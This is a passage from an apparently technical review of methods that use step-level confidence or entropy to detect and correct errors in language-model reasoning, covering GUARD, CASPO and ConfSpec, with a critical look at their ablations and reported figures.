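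Removing any one of the three branches while keeping the cut-off lowered accuracy by 2.7 to 5.5 points, so the cut-off is probably not the whole explanation either. The paper's ablations don't include a run with the cut-off but no branching, which would show how much the cut-off contributes alone.

They also don't include branching at random steps, so the gain can't be credited to locating errors. Moving the trigger to the 95th percentile, which makes it fire less often, lowered accuracy to 54.8%, and moving it to the 85th lowered accuracy to 58.0%. The number of interventions therefore seems to matter, but random interventions at the same rate might work equally well. The trigger depends only on the entropy of a step's first token, which may be high just because the step could be worded in several ways. Zhu and colleagues also compared these settings on the problems they used for the main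 results, so the chosen setting may look better than it would on new problems.

### Choosing a branch that is confidently wrong

GUARD uses high entropy to decide when to intervene and low entropy to decide what to keep. The second use is riskier because easy arithmetic on a wrong number can be more predictable than a correction. Suppose a model has written 12 × 15 = 170 and high entropy at the next step triggers an intervention. The first branch continues with 170 − 30 = 140 and 140 / 5 = 28, with an average entropy of 0.10. The "Wait" branch recalculates the product, goes back and forth between 170 and 180, and ends with 180, with an average entropy of 0.25. GUARD would keep the first branch because its entropy is lower.

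Earlier evidence suggests that this can happen often. In tests by Liu and colleagues, average entropy poorly predicted which steps were right, so choosing by entropy would sometimes be little better than choosing at random. *Pigeonholing* found that wrong answers already in the context can lower a model's entropy further.

GUARD's examples show its selection rule working in favorable cases. In one, QwQ-32B kept trying larger starting numbers to find one that would make three terms of a sequence prime. The branch that GUARD kept began with "Let me reconsider:" and used remainders after division by 8 to prove that three such terms are impossible. Without GUARD, the model had reached the same final answer, but only by guessing. Zhu and colleagues didn't compare the lowest-entropy branch with a randomly chosen one, which would show how much the selection rule contributes.

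### Showing a model its doubtful steps

Liu and colleagues tested whether their step scores, which measure agreement with correct solutions, help a model correct itself. They let a model retry MoreHopQA questions it had answered wrongly. In one condition, they told the model only that its previous answer was wrong. In the other, they also showed it its old reasoning with the low-confidence steps marked. The second condition improved the correction rate by up to 13.5%, with the largest gains for the two reasoning models.

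One question asked for the palindromic number closest to the year the publisher of the *Bellingham Review* was founded. The model used 1977, the year the magazine began, instead of 1886, the year its publisher, Western Washington University, was founded. Telling the model that its answer was wrong didn't help it find this mistake. After low confidence scores flagged the steps that relied on the mistake, the model switched to the university's founding year and got the right answer.

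Both conditions allowed one new attempt, so a second try can't explain the difference between them. But only the step-level prompt included the old reasoning, told the model not to follow the marked steps and required a different answer from the previous one. The last instruction alone could help, because it stops the model from repeating its mistake. Marking random steps in an otherwise identical prompt would isolate the effect of locating the error.

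The trial also could not show whether retries spoil right answers, because every answer in it was wrong. A deployed system would not know which answers to retry, and Theron's results suggest that marking sound steps would do some harm. Liu and colleagues did not compare the retry with an equal amount of extra sampling.

### Training on step confidence

If a model's entropy is a poor sign of error, training may improve it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable*, present a method called CASPO that tries to make models certain of correct steps and uncertain of wrong ones. The model being trained writes a step, and its average token entropy serves as its confidence. A second model that specializes in mathematics judges whether the step is correct. CASPO then builds pairs of a preferred and a rejected step:

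| The model's step | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, high confidence | no pair | no pair |
| Correct, low confidence | the model's own step | a likely alternative |
| Wrong | the second model's correct step | the model's own step |

The training method is direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of preferred steps relative to rejected ones. If r is the factor by which a step's probability has changed since training began, the loss is

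loss = −ln σ(β × [ln r(preferred) − ln r(rejected)])

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and β is 0.1. At the start both factors are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred step and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63. CASPO repeats the process in rounds, with each round starting from the model that the last one produced.

Training reportedly made the difference in entropy between correct and wrong steps much larger. In a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, average entropy before training was 0.38 in correct steps and 0.42 in wrong ones. After training, it was 0.22 in correct steps and 0.88 in wrong ones. For the mathematics version of the model, calibration error on 500 competition problems fell from 0.184 to 0.081. If these results hold up, training could turn entropy from a weak signal into a useful one.

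The trained model can then prune its own reasoning. It writes several candidates for each step, multiplies the step confidences along each branch, and drops branches whose product falls below a threshold. Among the finished branches, it returns the answer with the highest product. This rule favors short solutions. Ten steps at 0.95 give a product of 0.60, while five less certain steps at 0.92 give 0.66.

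Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 44.4% on five sets of mathematics problems before training, 50.6% after training, and 56.1% when pruning was added. A majority vote over ten samples from the trained model, the same budget as pruning, reached 53.9%. Across three models, pruning raised the trained model's accuracy by 3.9 to 5.5 points but beat the majority vote by only 1.5 to 2.2 points. Less than half of pruning's gain can therefore come from choosing branches by confidence instead of counting answers.

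Even that small advantage is doubtful because the gains are strangely uniform. For all three models, pruning raised scores by almost exactly 7% in relative terms on the three largest mathematics sets, and by almost exactly 5% on five sets of other reasoning problems. The majority vote raised every score on the same mathematics sets by about 4%. Gains normally vary across tests and models, so these figures need independent replication.

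Some of the gain from training may come from imitating the second model, which supplies a correct step whenever the first one errs. Methods that train on preferences without the confidence rule are a better comparison, and the best of them reached 49.1% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 1.5 points below CASPO. That difference includes the effect of CASPO's use of confidence and of any other differences between the methods. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy on final answers, so these scores don't show whether the trained model makes fewer early errors or recovers from more of them.

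Correcting errors about known facts may not require a second model. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu and colleagues found that small models could often answer correctly when asked separately about a fact they had got wrong in their reasoning. Step-level self-consistency training would teach a model to state the same fact in a solution as it does when asked separately. The model's separate answer could then serve as the preferred step. The method could also reinforce mistakes if the model gives the same wrong answer both times.

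### Deciding when to ask a larger model

Low confidence can also trigger a check by a stronger model. *ConfSpec* (Liu and He, 2026) uses this method to speed up reasoning. A model with 1.5 billion parameters drafts up to five steps, and a 32-billion-parameter model writes its own version of each in parallel. The small model then checks whether the two versions of each step mean the same thing. If it gives its answer a probability of at least 90%, the system accepts it. Otherwise the large model makes the comparison. At the first rejected step, the system discards the rest of the draft and the large model writes the next step.

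The confidence here is in whether two steps match, which is easier to judge than whether a step is correct. If both models make the same mistake, the small model can correctly have high confidence that the steps match, and the error stays in the chain.

The table gives average accuracy and speed on five sets of mathematics, science and coding problems for two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models.

| Who judges the match | Accuracy | Speed |
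|---|---|---|
| No drafting, large model writes everything | 82.0% | 1.00× |
| Small model always | 60.9% | 2.17× |
| Large model if confidence is below 80% | 72.6% | 1.83× |
| Large model if confidence is below 90% | 81.5% | 1.68× |
| Large model if confidence is below 95% | 81.7% | 1.56× |
| Large model always | 81.8% | 1.42× |

At the 90% threshold, the system kept nearly all of the large model's accuracy and ran 68% faster. It saves time more than computation, because the large model still writes its own version of every drafted step. It also doesn't correct errors that the large model would have made alone.

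In this trial, sending only the low-confidence cases to the large model was faster than sending all of them and almost as accurate. But lowering the confidence threshold from 90% to 80% reduced accuracy by 9 points on average, and by 19 points on the 2024 AIME problems. Small models tend to be overconfident, so a new model or task would need its own threshold.

Liu and He also measured how often the small models' verdicts matched the large model's. For the DeepSeek pair, agreement was 56% overall and 81% among confident verdicts, which made up 61% of the total. For a pair of Qwen3 models, the paper reports agreement of 71% overall and 87% among confident verdicts, which made up 85% of the total. These figures can't all describe the same set of verdicts, because 87% agreement on 85% of them implies at least 74% overall. The accuracy and speed results don't depend on the agreement figures.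 With the Qwen3 pair, the system scored 86.2% and ran 1.30 times as fast as the large model alone, which scored 86.3%.
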